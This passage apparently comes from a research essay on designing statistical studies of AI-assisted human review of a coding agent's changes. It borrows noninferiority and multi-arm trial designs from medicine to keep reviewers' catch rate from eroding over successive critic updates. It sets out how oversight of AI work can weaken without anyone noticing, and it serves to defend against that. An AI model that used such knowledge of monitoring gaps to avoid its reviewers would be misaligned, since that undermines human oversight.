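Another safeguard is to require the new arrangement to be superior on at least one outcome and noninferior on the rest. The FDA explains that a successful superiority trial needs no outside information to interpret, whereas a noninferiority trial depends on the comparator having worked as expected. Carelessness in running a trial also makes superiority harder to show.

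In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against a defendant who had not responded. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The paper also reports no evidence that assistance reduced recall, which corresponds to the catch rate. This is weaker than showing noninferiority on recall, which requires a margin.

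Showing that an assistant saves time is easy, but it does not show that the study could have detected a loss in the catch rate. If a company accepted a small loss at every update in exchange for faster review, the catch rate could still fall a long way. Requiring a higher catch rate prevents this but takes a large study. If an assistant raises the rate from 80% to 83%, showing superiority takes about 3,500 planted faults per group. Requiring superiority on only one important type of fault may be a reasonable compromise when the assistant helps a great deal with that type.

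### Testing several levels of review at once

A company may also reduce human review in steps. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of faults when they have 20 minutes per change, 77% with 16 minutes, 73% with 12 and 69% with 8. Each step loses less than 5 points, so all of them could pass in a series of large studies that each test one step. If a single study compared every level with 20 minutes, only the cut to 16 would pass.

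Medicine has faced the same problem with treatment lengths. *Randomized clinical trials to identify optimal antibiotic treatment duration* describes how successive British trials shortened tuberculosis treatment from 18 months to 6. Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking non-inferiority*, proposed testing many lengths in one trial instead, which became known as the DURATIONS design:

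1. The trial randomly assigns patients to several durations, usually five to seven, including the current one.
2. Researchers fit a smooth curve that relates duration to cure rate, so that each group also provides information about the others.
3. They choose the shortest duration whose cure rate is within the margin of the longest duration's, allowing for uncertainty in the curve.

*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* explains that its design avoids biocreep as long as all the treatment durations are in the same trial. The margin can also vary, with a larger loss allowed for a much shorter treatment. In simulations with 500 patients and a 10-point margin, the preferred version was intended to recommend too short a treatment no more than 2.5% of the time. It exceeded that rate in 4 of 16 scenarios, reaching 6.7% in the worst.

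In *How to design a ROCI (Response Over Continuous Intervention) randomised trial*, Quartagno, Ghorani and colleagues (2026) rename the design because it also works for doses and for the time between treatments. Their example is a lung cancer trial that gives the drug pembrolizumab every 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 weeks. The trial would have needed 1,750 patients for an 80% chance of identifying exactly the best interval. To finish sooner, the researchers reduced this to 1,100 and aimed instead to find any acceptable interval longer than the current one.

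In oversight, the curve could relate minutes of human review to the catch rate, with zero minutes as the no-review group. The design suits planned cuts in review time but not updates to the critic. Critics do not vary along a single scale, so one critic's results are of little use for predicting another's, and a study cannot include a critic that does not exist yet.

### Matching safeguards to failures

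The safeguards address different failures, so a company will usually need more than one.

| Failure | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The margin exceeds everything reviewers add | No-review group | Reviewers may have become worse |
| Small losses add up over many updates | Unassisted group in every study | The unassisted rate may itself have fallen |
| Reviewers lose skill | Scheduled remeasurement and a floor | Neither restores the lost skill |
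| A new agent's faults are harder to see | Refreshed fault bank | Mistakes nobody has discovered yet |
| A careless study hides a loss | Required superiority on the catch rate for some faults | Losses on other faults |
| Successive cuts reduce review time | One study of several review times | Later changes to the assistant |

A company with a limited budget could start with a no-review group and a floor, because neither needs unassisted reviewers. It could then add an unassisted group when it replaces the coding agent or makes a major change to the critic.

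### Objections to a fixed standard

A study needs unassisted reviews of only a sample of changes, so volume alone would not seriously hinder measurement, even if AI systems soon produce too much work for anyone to review unassisted. However, the comparison should reflect the volume. If unassisted reviewers could read only a third of the changes in the time available, the study should compare the total number of faults each group finds in the same number of hours.

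A more serious obstacle is that some faults are hard to find without assistance. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that when an AI drafts a legal document and leaves out an important precedent, a reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the research. Unassisted review could then take as long as the original work. Evaluators could still run a study with planted omissions, since they would know what is missing, but each review would take a long time. If people can no longer find such faults unaided at all, a finding of "no worse than unassisted review" becomes worthless. The company then has to show that assisted reviewers do better than no review by a fixed amount and exceed a minimum level of performance.

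Skilled unassisted reviewers may also become scarce as everyone gets used to working with a critic. The three-group design helps because it needs fewer of them. In the example where reviewers add 15 points, 460 faults at 20 per person would take 23 unassisted reviewers, or about 45 with the earlier allowance for correlated judgements. A company could pay a small panel to keep practising without AI. The panel would provide a stable reference, but its members might be more skilled or motivated than ordinary reviewers, so its results wouldn't show how everyone else performs unaided. A small panel also needs a suitable statistical test. *A studentized permutation test for three-arm trials in the 'gold standard' design* (2016) offers one for three-group studies that is intended to work well with small samples.

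The objection that strict standards will block useful assistants is partly right. Lev and colleagues warn that overly strict margins make comparisons with active drugs impractical and so encourage researchers to keep using placebos. Similarly, a company facing a strict margin could skip the oversight study. A strict margin could also rule out a critic that misses slightly more faults per change but lets reviewers read three times as many changes.

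Measuring total faults found, with a separate requirement for severe faults, would solve the second problem. The company can also adopt an assistant without making it the comparator for later tests. Suppose a critic lowers the catch rate from 80% to 74% but saves so much time that the company adopts it anyway. The company can record the loss and its reasons for accepting it, and still test the next critic against the original 80%, because the standard falls only if 74% becomes the new reference.
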